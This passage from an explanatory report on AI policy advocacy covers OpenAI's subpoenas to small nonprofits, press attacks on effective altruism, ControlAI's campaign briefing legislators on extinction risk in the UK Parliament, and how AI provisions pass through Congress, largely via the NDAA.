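OpenAI had a similar suspicion about a different rival. Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53 and filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in a lawsuit against OpenAI. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at dinner time. Calvin said the subpoena demanded all his private communications about the bill (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

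Tyler Johnston also received one. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded the group, the answer would have been "man I wish".

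OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are routine in litigation. He said Encode had taken Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing it. According to The Decoder, Kwon also told critics that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards. But those comments asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a federal safety agreement or joined the EU's code of practice, and Calvin thought this could exempt the biggest developers from key requirements.

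Encode's brief gave OpenAI some reason to ask who was paying for it, but it is less clear why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great." Encode refused to hand over documents on the grounds that Musk doesn't fund it, and in October Calvin said OpenAI had not responded.

Calvin kept quiet until the governor had signed SB 53, because a public fight with OpenAI might have drawn attention away from the bill. Practitioners say newcomers lack this kind of restraint. Jason Green-Lowe was also discreet, and wouldn't name the offices that had accepted the Center for AI Policy's edits. But as the subpoenas show, an advocate may not be able to keep a promise of discretion if a company's lawyers demand the emails.

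### The coverage in 2026

By 2026 the attacks had spread from particular organisations to effective altruism, the movement many of their staff came from. In September, the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that public worry about AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. But several alarming AI incidents happened in the same months, so this doesn't show that the attacks failed. They could still sway their more likely audience, Republican legislators who don't want to side with people the administration has named as opponents. The movement is an easy target because about 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites.

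The same month, Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. Sources differ on whether to count Anthropic with the industry or with the safety side. Campaign Legal Center's study of election spending, *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), lists it with OpenAI among the industry's big donors, while Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, covers the safety side's spending.

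Some of the published totals are almost useless. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a Bull Moose Project report, which says that donors centred on Coefficient Giving have spent $5.9 billion. The blog post calls the article deceptive. By the report's own figures, about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the total, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving also funds a lot of work unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention.

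A better-founded concern is where the next money will come from. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the possible new funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two AI companies going public. Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, which answers the accusation of personal profit. But the nonprofits' budgets would still depend on the share prices of companies they want the government to regulate. Newcomers should expect staffers to ask about this, and saying "we're independent" won't help much unless they can say what share of their budget comes from this money.

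Members of Congress have also begun asking about money. In July 2026, Rep. Gooden's office (2026) published a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign-linked groups involved in AI advocacy were breaking disclosure laws.

### Three days in Austin

The AI industry also pays to spend time with congressional staff. At the end of May 2026, the ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is a technology trade association, flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two Democrats, one of them Lieu, who co-chair their party's AI task force.

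Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal AI law that would ban new state AI rules for three years. The trade association, which had lobbied for a federal override of state laws, praised the draft, while Public Citizen, a consumer group, condemned it.

Most of the 269-page draft must have existed before the trip, since nobody writes that much in four days, though the timing looks bad. The draft would also require outside safety audits of large developers twice a year, whereas the association had lobbied for voluntary standards. Lieu's doubts about regulating frontier models were on record two years before his aide went to Austin. Someone who knew only about the trip could easily have attributed those doubts to Google's hospitality.

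The case against Horizon depends on the same kind of inference. Reporters can document that a donor paid a nonprofit, that the nonprofit paid a fellow and that the fellow worked for a senator who wrote a bill, but they can't observe what the senator would have written without the fellow. A fair reader should discount both stories equally, or worry about both. The two differ in degree. A fellow has a year or two to influence an office, compared with three days for a trip, but the Austin aides held permanent and mostly senior jobs, and their hosts had a direct commercial interest in the law. Companies can also reach officials in many other ways, including through their own lobbyists and, in Britain, meetings with ministers. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a jump in the third quarter of the year. Stretton was working at POGO, a watchdog, when he criticised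 Horizon, so at least one critic has applied much the same standard to both sides.

### Whether offices changed their behaviour

None of these reports names an office that stopped hosting fellows or taking meetings. This is only weak evidence that the coverage did not badly damage newcomers' standing, because an office can stop answering a group's emails without any reporter hearing about it. Horizon has kept growing, though, which also suggests that the damage was limited.

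The clearest sign that the press coverage did harm may be Collin Burns's quick removal from the government's AI testing centre, if hostility to Anthropic was the reason. The coverage may also have frightened off some donors, as one commenter on Green-Lowe's essays suspected.

A more useful test would compare offices that got a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one but couldn't find a match. If the two groups later introduced similar AI bills, the fellows probably mattered less than Politico's critics feared. Horizon presumably knows which offices belong to each group.

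At least one member of Congress is hiring an AI expert directly. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican whom Trump has endorsed, is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI in the next Congress, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). This is apparently the first time a House member has recruited personal staff for AI alone. Moran said he wanted someone who didn't also have to cover other issues, and didn't mention the controversy over outside fellowships. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, broadly approves of those fellowships but asked Transformer why Congress relies on them when it could hire the people itself. Congress once had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year when it closed in the 1990s, or about $45 million in today's money. Open Philanthropy spent less than a tenth of that on Horizon's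 first cohort.

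## Counts from a campaign of direct briefings in the UK Parliament

A fellow works inside one office and usually has little reason to bring up human extinction. In Britain, staff at the nonprofit ControlAI instead write to legislators they have never met, tell them that AI could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement about it. Practitioners' advice suggests this would go badly. ControlAI has published enough numbers to check whether it did, though nearly all of them come from ControlAI itself or from people close to it.

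### Cold emails and a 45-minute briefing

Leticia García Martínez, who leads the work in Parliament, described the method in two posts, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026). ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for members who were already interested in AI, found this slow, and began emailing widely instead. Members who didn't reply got reminders. Nobody was angry about the reminders, and a few people said thank you.

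ControlAI offered a 45-minute briefing, usually given by two people. A member of the House of Commons (an MP) typically has three to five staffers, many of whom deal with constituents' problems. Some peers, the members of the unelected House of Lords, have no staff. Hardly anyone on these teams had time to study AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and García Martínez judged that 80 to 85% of the legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI.

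The briefers start by showing the legislator a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they let the legislator read the list of signatories. They use the statement rather than their own assertion that AI might kill everyone because a stranger from a campaign group has little authority to say so. Then they explain that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, and show experiments, polls and press cuttings. Some legislators suspect the company heads of hyping their product. The briefers answer that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, left Google to warn about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

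At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks the legislator to sign its own statement, which includes the experts' view on extinction, a warning that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and a call for the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. ControlAI later suggests further steps to signatories, such as speaking in a debate.

### What the numbers add up to

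By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 126 of them to a legislator in person and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. By 5 May, 125 legislators had signed the statement. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords.

The May figure comes from an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They also let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclosed all this and asked readers to criticise the work.

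The sources give different start dates for the campaign. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and the systematic ones to November. The evaluation counts from December, as does a summary of results by Andrea (2026), a ControlAI staff member. The dates are compatible if ControlAI held some trial meetings first and then expanded. The choice of date affects claims about speed, because 125 signatures is a rate of 94 a year over the evaluation's 16 months but 75 a year counting from September.

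About 48.5% of the legislators who had a meeting and had not already backed the campaign signed afterwards, up from one in three in May 2025. This rate is high, but legislators who agree to meet a stranger for 45 minutes are probably more open to persuasion than those who ignore an emailed invitation. By the evaluation's estimate, the signatories are about 9% of the legislators ControlAI could have recruited.

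The rate also implies that many people signed without a briefing. ControlAI reported a little over 160 meetings. Even if every one had been with a legislator who hadn't yet signed, a 48.5% rate would give about 78 signatures, leaving more than 40 from people who signed by email or before their meeting. Emails from constituents explain only a few of these. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent more than 10,000, and the evaluation attributes five to ten signatures to them.

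García Martínez attributes the growth to legislators recruiting their colleagues. In this account, the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, numbers then grew steadily to 40 or 50, and after that supporters began introducing other members. The totals partly fit this. Supporters rose from about 23 in May 2025, a third of the 70 legislators briefed by then, to more than 110 in January 2026, or roughly 11 new ones a month. But ControlAI then added at most 15 more by early May. During this slower period, García Martínez wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". ControlAI may have run out of easy recruits, or its three or so parliamentary staff may have been busy with legislation.

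### The prediction that nobody would sign

Early on, García Martínez showed the statement to several staffers and MPs, who all predicted that nobody would put their name to it because it contained the word "extinction". García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed them, but ControlAI kept the word.

The people who made this prediction work in Parliament, and they were completely wrong. They were probably thinking of what their colleagues had signed before, and hardly anyone had asked those colleagues to sign anything like this. Practitioners know a lot about how offices treat familiar requests, but this helps less with new ones. A newcomer told that something can't be said in politics could reasonably ask who has tried saying it.

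The statement is milder than it sounds, though. A legislator who signs it says only that eminent people have called for action on the risk of extinction from AI, without personally claiming that AI may cause extinction. The Labour government had already promised binding regulation, so a Labour MP could sign without contradicting the party, and a Conservative could sign to remind the government of a promise it hadn't kept. The staffers could still be right if they meant that members would not predict extinction in their own names, because signing didn't require them to.

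García Martínez's more general lesson is to ask how many people the feedback came from. García Martínez would change a minor point after two or three objections, but wants far more evidence before changing a core message. This is sensible if the advocate is strict about what counts as core, but it could also excuse ignoring good advice for years.

### Where ControlAI agrees with the practitioners

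García Martínez agrees with practitioners on most other matters. Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, García Martínez has tried to mention possible next steps much earlier. Staffers in Washington had the same complaint about Orpheus, who arrived without a draft bill.

At a short meeting that was already running late, an MP offered to buy coffee. García Martínez looked at the queue and declined, but a colleague accepted, and the MP spent five minutes in the queue. The colleague explained afterwards that people who can't spare time for anything except their talking points look as if they want to make a sale and leave, and García Martínez now accepts when an MP offers coffee.

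García Martínez also advises advocates to decide in advance what they can give up. Someone who wants a price on carbon may prefer a tax to tradable permits, but if either would work, insisting on the tax could mean losing the whole policy. García Martínez compares this to losing a building permit over a windowsill.

ControlAI thus rejects the advice to be indirect about extinction but accepts much of the rest. Even when speaking directly, its briefers take care over relationships and reputation, relying on the authority of Hinton and others rather than their own. Because the campaign combined its blunt message with reminders, coffee and a list of famous names, its results don't show how well the message would work without them.

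### Eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most resource-efficient they had found. Two of the others are weak comparisons for speed in Parliament, because Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. Three more, the Conservative Environment Network, the Net Zero Scrutiny Group and the anti-poverty charity Results UK, gained support much more slowly. The remaining three came closest to ControlAI's pace. The yearly rates below are calculated from the evaluation's totals.

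| Campaign | Sign-ups | Period | Staff working on Parliament | Sign-ups a year | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators | 16 months | about 3 | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs, 54 peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 118 |

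ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. Its overall lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. It also wasn't clearly more efficient, since it got about 31 signatures for each year of one person's work in Parliament, while Zero Hour got between 22 and 45, depending on whether it had two such staff or one.

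A good reply in the evaluation is that ControlAI started with a much stranger subject. When it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. By contrast, 61% of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge launched, and Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days. The Big Ask had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 letter-writers. The MPs it counted as sign-ups had signed an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits an MP to very little.

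The evaluation treats the subject's novelty only as a handicap, but novelty can also make signing easier. Few MPs had a position on superintelligence to defend, and voters were unlikely to punish them for signing, so it may have carried very little political risk for a backbencher (an MP with no government or party leadership post).

### From signatures to legislation

Signing doesn't commit an MP to vote for anything. The UK government normally has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its timetable, so a backbencher's proposal rarely becomes law unless ministers support it. About 190 MPs supported Zero Hour, but when its bill was debated in January 2025, the government didn't back it and MPs voted to adjourn. The Big Ask succeeded because the government took up its idea, announcing a climate bill 18 months after the campaign launched and passing it in 2008.

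ControlAI has much less access to the people who make such decisions. The evaluators searched official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found that ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind met that department's ministers 37 times, more than all the non-industry groups combined. The evaluators note that the comparison is somewhat unfair because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and peers. It has also briefed the prime minister's office. But it takes a minister to turn a backbencher's idea into a government bill.

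Supporters did start using Parliament's procedures. In January 2026 the subject came up in two Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* records a peer urging the government to say publicly that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and to prevent its development in Britain.

In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a government cybersecurity bill. It would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The bill had not passed when the parliamentary session ended in April, and the government carried it over to the next one, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Sobel telling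 the Commons on 2 June that there was "no big red button" for such a shutdown.

The Commons finished with the bill on 16 June. Sobel spoke, but MPs voted on only three amendments, not including Sobel's, and rejected all three, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill therefore went to the Lords without Sobel's amendment. By 21 August, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron had proposed a very similar clause, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Peers don't vote in Grand Committee, so a single objection there is enough to stop an amendment until a later stage.

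The amendment would also have done less about superintelligence than its supporters suggested. Sobel said it covered the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centres. But the text, printed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), allows a shutdown only when an AI system has already helped to compromise a computer network and the result could be catastrophic. A company could therefore have trained a superintelligent system without triggering the power. Superintelligence appears only in a list of possible causes that ministers would have to discuss in a report every six months.

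ControlAI then drafted a bill for what it really wants, a ban on developing superintelligence, and Sobel introduced it on 8 September. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement. This much stronger request attracted about three-quarters as many names from the UK Parliament as the original statement had by May, which suggests that not all of ControlAI's supporters were signing out of politeness. However, the two lists may not contain the same people, and alarming AI incidents that summer could have changed some minds.

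The government said the bill was not the right approach. Such bills have little chance of passing without government backing, so members usually propose them to raise awareness (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). The Commons was due to consider Sobel's bill again on 13 November. Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, also pressed for a full debate on restricting superintelligence. Mansfield expected it on the evening of 26 October (*Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, 2026), but on 18 November Davies described the first such debate as yet to come (*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026). If Davies was right, Sobel's bill did not receive a proper debate on 13 November.

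### Whether to say "extinction"

García Martínez defends candour mainly as a way to keep trust. Legislators talk to each other, so an advocate who tells Conservatives one thing and Labour another will eventually be caught. Orpheus reached a similar view in Washington, where insiders seemed too quick to discourage newcomers from speaking plainly.

A second argument is that indirect advocacy can produce laws that don't address the advocates' main concern. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a LessWrong post whose writer has since changed some of these views, describes a hypothetical case in which advocates win rules against AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons, without mentioning their larger worry. The companies solve that problem and keep building more powerful systems. The advocates must then admit to the same legislators that they were worried about something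 else all along, and ask them to reopen a law that everyone considers finished. The post adds that talk of dangerous capabilities can backfire by making governments want those capabilities for themselves.

Commenters on the post disagreed. One argued that advocates can push for modest rules and mention extinction when it helps, and that working on modest rules gives them contacts and experience they will need later. Another used invented probabilities to argue for imperfect regulation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI develops gradually, in which case imperfect regulation has a 50% chance of saving us. If AI develops suddenly, imperfect regulation has no chance. Suppose also that a campaign focused on extinction has a 5% chance either way. Imperfect regulation then has a 40% chance of working (0.8 × 0.5), eight times that of the direct campaign.

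ControlAI's first statement named the risk of extinction but asked only for the binding regulation that the government had already promised, and it got 125 signatures. The calculation leaves out this combination because it assumes that advocates have to choose between a direct warning and a modest request. The later bill is closer to the commenter's direct campaign, and the government rejected it within days.

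Critics also say that talk of extinction costs the speaker credibility. ControlAI's figures can't settle this, because about half of the legislators declined to sign, and some of them may have privately judged the briefers "not serious". In America, Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported that AI "doomers" had lost their foothold with policymakers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that some people regard doom-laden warnings as another kind of hype for the industry and would rather discuss AI's effects on a human scale.

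In Britain, there is less evidence that candour polarises people. The letter to Burnham had signatories from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. García Martínez found that a member's background, such as a computer science degree or an interest in environmental problems, made more difference to a meeting than their party did.

Candour may also have changed what other members felt able to say. By December 2025, MPs were calling for a ban on superintelligence, which hardly any of them had heard of a year earlier. But García Martínez also credits causes outside the campaign, namely the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. A comparison with parliaments where ControlAI had no campaign, such as those of France and Italy, could help estimate how much of the change it caused, but the evaluation compares the campaign only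 with other British ones.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has since taken the same approach abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 legislators in about nine months. Andrea credits this work with leading to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where Andrea and several other prominent advocates testified. Hearings are a stronger result than signatures because a committee must spend its own time on them, but it can hold them without ever proposing a law.

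The campaign has been harder in the United States. Over a similar period, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and met staff from more than 90 offices. In Britain, nine out of ten of García Martínez's first briefings were with a legislator in person. On its American web page, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings and 195,000 messages from constituents, but does not say how many members have signed anything.

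Staffing probably explains much of the difference. A British peer with no staff has to read the email personally and may welcome a 45-minute explanation, while a member of Congress has a legislative assistant to take the meeting. Unlike members of Congress, peers also never face re-election, and they made up over a third of the people García Martínez briefed.

An American bill against superintelligence now has sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. On 3 September 2026, five days before Sobel introduced the British bill, they announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI temporarily, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. ControlAI calls itself strictly non-partisan, but both sponsors are well to the left, which could make a ban harder for Republicans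 to support. Sobel's bill had support in several parties but lacked the government's, which it needed most. Sanders and Casar were both in the minority in their chambers when they announced their bill.

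## How AI provisions move through Congress

Introducing a bill is the easiest part of making a federal law, because any member of Congress can do it on any subject. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had finished this step when they announced their bill to ban superintelligence. After a bill is introduced, a long series of people can stop it, most of them by doing nothing. Practitioners complain that newcomers don't know who these people are or when each of them decides.

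### From a draft to a committee vote

A staffer usually starts by sending the idea to the Office of the Legislative Counsel. Each chamber has one, and its lawyers turn a member's idea into legal language without taking a side on the policy. They work only for members and committees, so an advocate who has written a bill must find a member or committee to submit it, and the lawyers will probably rewrite it. Nobody can veto a bill at this stage, but it can't advance without a sponsor.

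The sponsor then recruits cosponsors. They have no formal power, and even a long list of them may not get a bill to a vote. The Honoring Our Fallen Heroes Act, which covers survivor benefits for families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, had 175 House cosponsors by December 2025. Its language became law only as part of the annual defence bill, the NDAA (Ripon Advance, *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA*, 2025). One cosponsor from the other party who sits on the relevant committee can help a bill more than a hundred who don't, which is why Senator Kelly's office spent so long searching for one to support its AI literacy bill.

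In each chamber, the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the rules, in practice decides which committee receives a new bill. The Senate normally picks the committee responsible for the bill's main subject. The House can send a bill to several committees, and any of their chairs can then delay it by not acting on it. Committees fiercely protect their authority over their subjects, and a chair may oppose a bill mainly because another committee wrote it. A bill's wording can therefore determine which committee controls it. A bill that changes export law goes to the Banking Committee in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House, while one that requires AI developers to test their products would probably go to the committees that handle commerce.

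A committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. Most bills never get one. House members can force a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign a petition, but this rarely works because some members of the majority have to defy their own leaders. In September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup, but that the markup depended on a deal between the parties, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

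### Floor time, holds and the 60-vote threshold

A bill that gets through committee still needs time on the floor. In the House, the majority party's leaders control the schedule, and the Rules Committee, which answers to the Speaker, decides which amendments members can offer. For bills with few opponents, leaders can use a shortcut called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass.

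The Senate is much slower. Its majority leader decides what to bring up, but senators can keep debating until 60 of the 100 vote to stop, a step called cloture. The leader may need cloture twice, once to begin work on a bill and again to finish it, and each round can take days. The minority party can therefore block most bills, and floor time is so scarce that leaders won't use it on a bill they expect to fail. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call that he saw no AI proposal "to the point that it's going to have a vote".

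The Senate's shortcut is unanimous consent. The leader asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the bill passes in less than a minute. Party leaders check with their members beforehand, and a senator can warn them that he or she would object, which is called a hold. The leader must then either drop the bill or spend several days on it, so one senator can stop nearly any minor bill.

Finally, both chambers have to pass the same text. They can appoint a conference committee to write it, or send amended versions back and forth. A chamber that won't agree to the other's changes can stop the bill, even if both have voted for some version of it. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

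### How often bills pass

In 2021 and 2022, members introduced about 15,000 bills, and 362 became law (roughly 2.4%). In the next two years they introduced more than 16,000, and 274 became law (about 1.7%). Many of these laws were minor. A more recent minor law, one of five bills the president signed on 2 December 2026, transfers land to the Shingle Springs Band of Miwok Indians (White House, *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834*, 2026). A bill like that can use both shortcuts because hardly anyone has a reason to object.

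None of the three bills that the Center for AI Policy helped to edit became law. If each had the average 1.7% chance of becoming law, all three would fail about 95% of the time, so we can infer almost nothing about the group's skill from this result.

The number of AI bills depends on what counts as one. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* listed more than 150 in the 2023–24 Congress, and none became law on its own. If AI bills passed at the average rate for all bills, we would expect two or three to pass, with about an 8% chance that none would. AI bills may have done a little worse than others, but these numbers don't prove it, especially since many of the bills overlapped and so were not really separate attempts.

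Counting only stand-alone laws also misses a lot of what Congress enacts. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) matched the text of bills from 1993 to 2014 against the laws of the period to find "hitchhikers", bills that seemed to have died but became law as provisions of other bills. More Senate bills became law by hitchhiking on House bills than by passing on their own. Counting hitchhikers as successes made Congress look more productive and made the advantage of the majority party and of senior members look smaller.

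This is good news for a newcomer whose best contact is a junior member of the minority, but it shouldn't change expectations much. Even if hitchhiking had doubled the success rate for 2023–24, about 29 bills out of 30 would still have failed. Text matching also can't show whether the sponsor got the provision into the larger bill or someone else had the same idea, and it can miss text that never existed as a separate bill.

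Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened inside the NDAA. Kraus, now a journalist, previously worked at the Center for AI Policy.

AI provisions are attached to large bills mostly because floor time is short. A provision inside a large bill doesn't need its own slot in the schedule, cloture votes or signing ceremony. If the bill also covers military pay, members who dislike the provision have to decide whether to vote against both. Opponents therefore try to get the provision removed before the final vote, which they can often do in private.

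### How Congress assembles the defence bill

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century. Work starts in the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, whose chairs each prepare a text for markup, usually in late spring. The House committee approved its bill for 2027 on 4 June 2026, after a 14-hour debate (Washington Examiner, *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate*, 2026). A provision in the chair's text has an advantage because an opponent needs the votes to remove it. Offices collect ideas for the markup months earlier, so advocates should talk to them in winter.

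The House Rules Committee chooses which of the hundreds of proposed amendments reach the floor, and leaders group the uncontroversial ones so that members can adopt them in a single vote. AI amendments adopted this way tend to be modest. According to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025), the House included in its 2026 defense bill requests for annual reports on the Pentagon's use of AI in its business operations and for an analysis of tools against hostile uses of AI, but left out three bills on chips and remote access to them.

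The Senate often has time for only a few separate votes on amendments, so the chairman and ranking member of Armed Services assemble a managers' package of amendments that both parties can accept. Before they include something outside military policy, they generally ask the leaders of the committee responsible for that subject. This gives a banking or commerce chair a say over a bill that never came to their committee.

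The House and Senate must then agree on a single text. In recent years, congressional leaders have mostly not used a formal conference committee. Instead, the chairs and ranking members of the two Armed Services Committees, known as the "Big Four", negotiate in private with their staff and party leaders. Experienced lobbyists address them directly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated 6 October, names only those four.

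The negotiators publish their compromise in December. It often runs to more than a thousand pages, and both chambers vote on it within days, with almost no chance to amend it. To save time, the negotiators may put the text into another bill that has already passed one chamber. The NDAA for 2026 became law as S. 1071, which began as a bill to remove one man's remains from a military cemetery in Texas. Anyone tracking the Senate's original defence bill by its number would have concluded that it had failed.

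The president takes part in these negotiations too. According to AIP, a federation of physics societies, Donald Trump reportedly threatened a veto in 2025 over provisions on collective bargaining and the names of military bases, and the negotiators removed those provisions. They also dropped a research security bill that the House had pushed for.

### Spending bills and reconciliation

The NDAA can authorise spending, but the money has to come from an appropriations act. In each chamber, different committees write the two bills. So a newcomer who gets a $10 million testing programme into the NDAA may find that it is authorised but has no funding.

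Appropriations committees also publish a report or explanatory statement with each bill, telling agencies how to use the money. This report language is not usually law, but agencies mostly follow it because the same committee will decide their budget next year. Committees can also use these documents to criticize the administration. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends more than $1 trillion and criticizes the administration for relying on "one-time infusions of cash" for the military.

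An advocate could ask for a sentence directing an agency to report on how it tests AI models. The chair and ranking member of one subcommittee can grant or refuse the request, usually in spring, and the sentence doesn't need 60 votes of its own. But a later committee can forget about it, and a reluctant agency can respond with a thin report.

Budget reconciliation is the only common way for a major bill to pass the Senate without 60 votes. Congress first adopts a budget in which it tells particular committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts. The Senate then limits debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it.

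The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, stops the majority from using budget reconciliation to pass provisions unrelated to the budget. A provision breaks the rule if it doesn't change spending or revenue, or if the change is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Any senator can object, and the parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid. If the objection is upheld, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it, but the rest of the bill goes ahead.

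A requirement to test frontier models before release would almost certainly fail in reconciliation, since its purpose isn't budgetary. Money for the government's testing centre would have a much better chance. As an example of what can get through, Kraus cites the 2025 reconciliation law's limits on energy tax credits for projects with links to certain foreign companies, which could affect how America powers its data centres. People who want to regulate through reconciliation therefore try to attach their rule to money, as Republicans did in 2025 when they tied a pause on state AI laws to broadband funds.

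The majority also has to stay united. In November 2026, Senate majority leader John Thune called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes for a large defence package that the administration wanted to pass this way, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* (2026).

### The National AI Initiative Act

Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced this bill in March 2020 with Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican. It set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, authorised research institutes and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The bill never got a floor vote of its own. In July the House put it into the NDAA for 2021, and the negotiators kept it in the final version.

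The House approved the final text by 335 to 78 on 8 December and the Senate by 84 to 13 three days later. Trump vetoed the whole package on 23 December, partly because it did not repeal Section 230 and partly because it would rename military bases. Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, and the NDAA became law on 1 January 2021.

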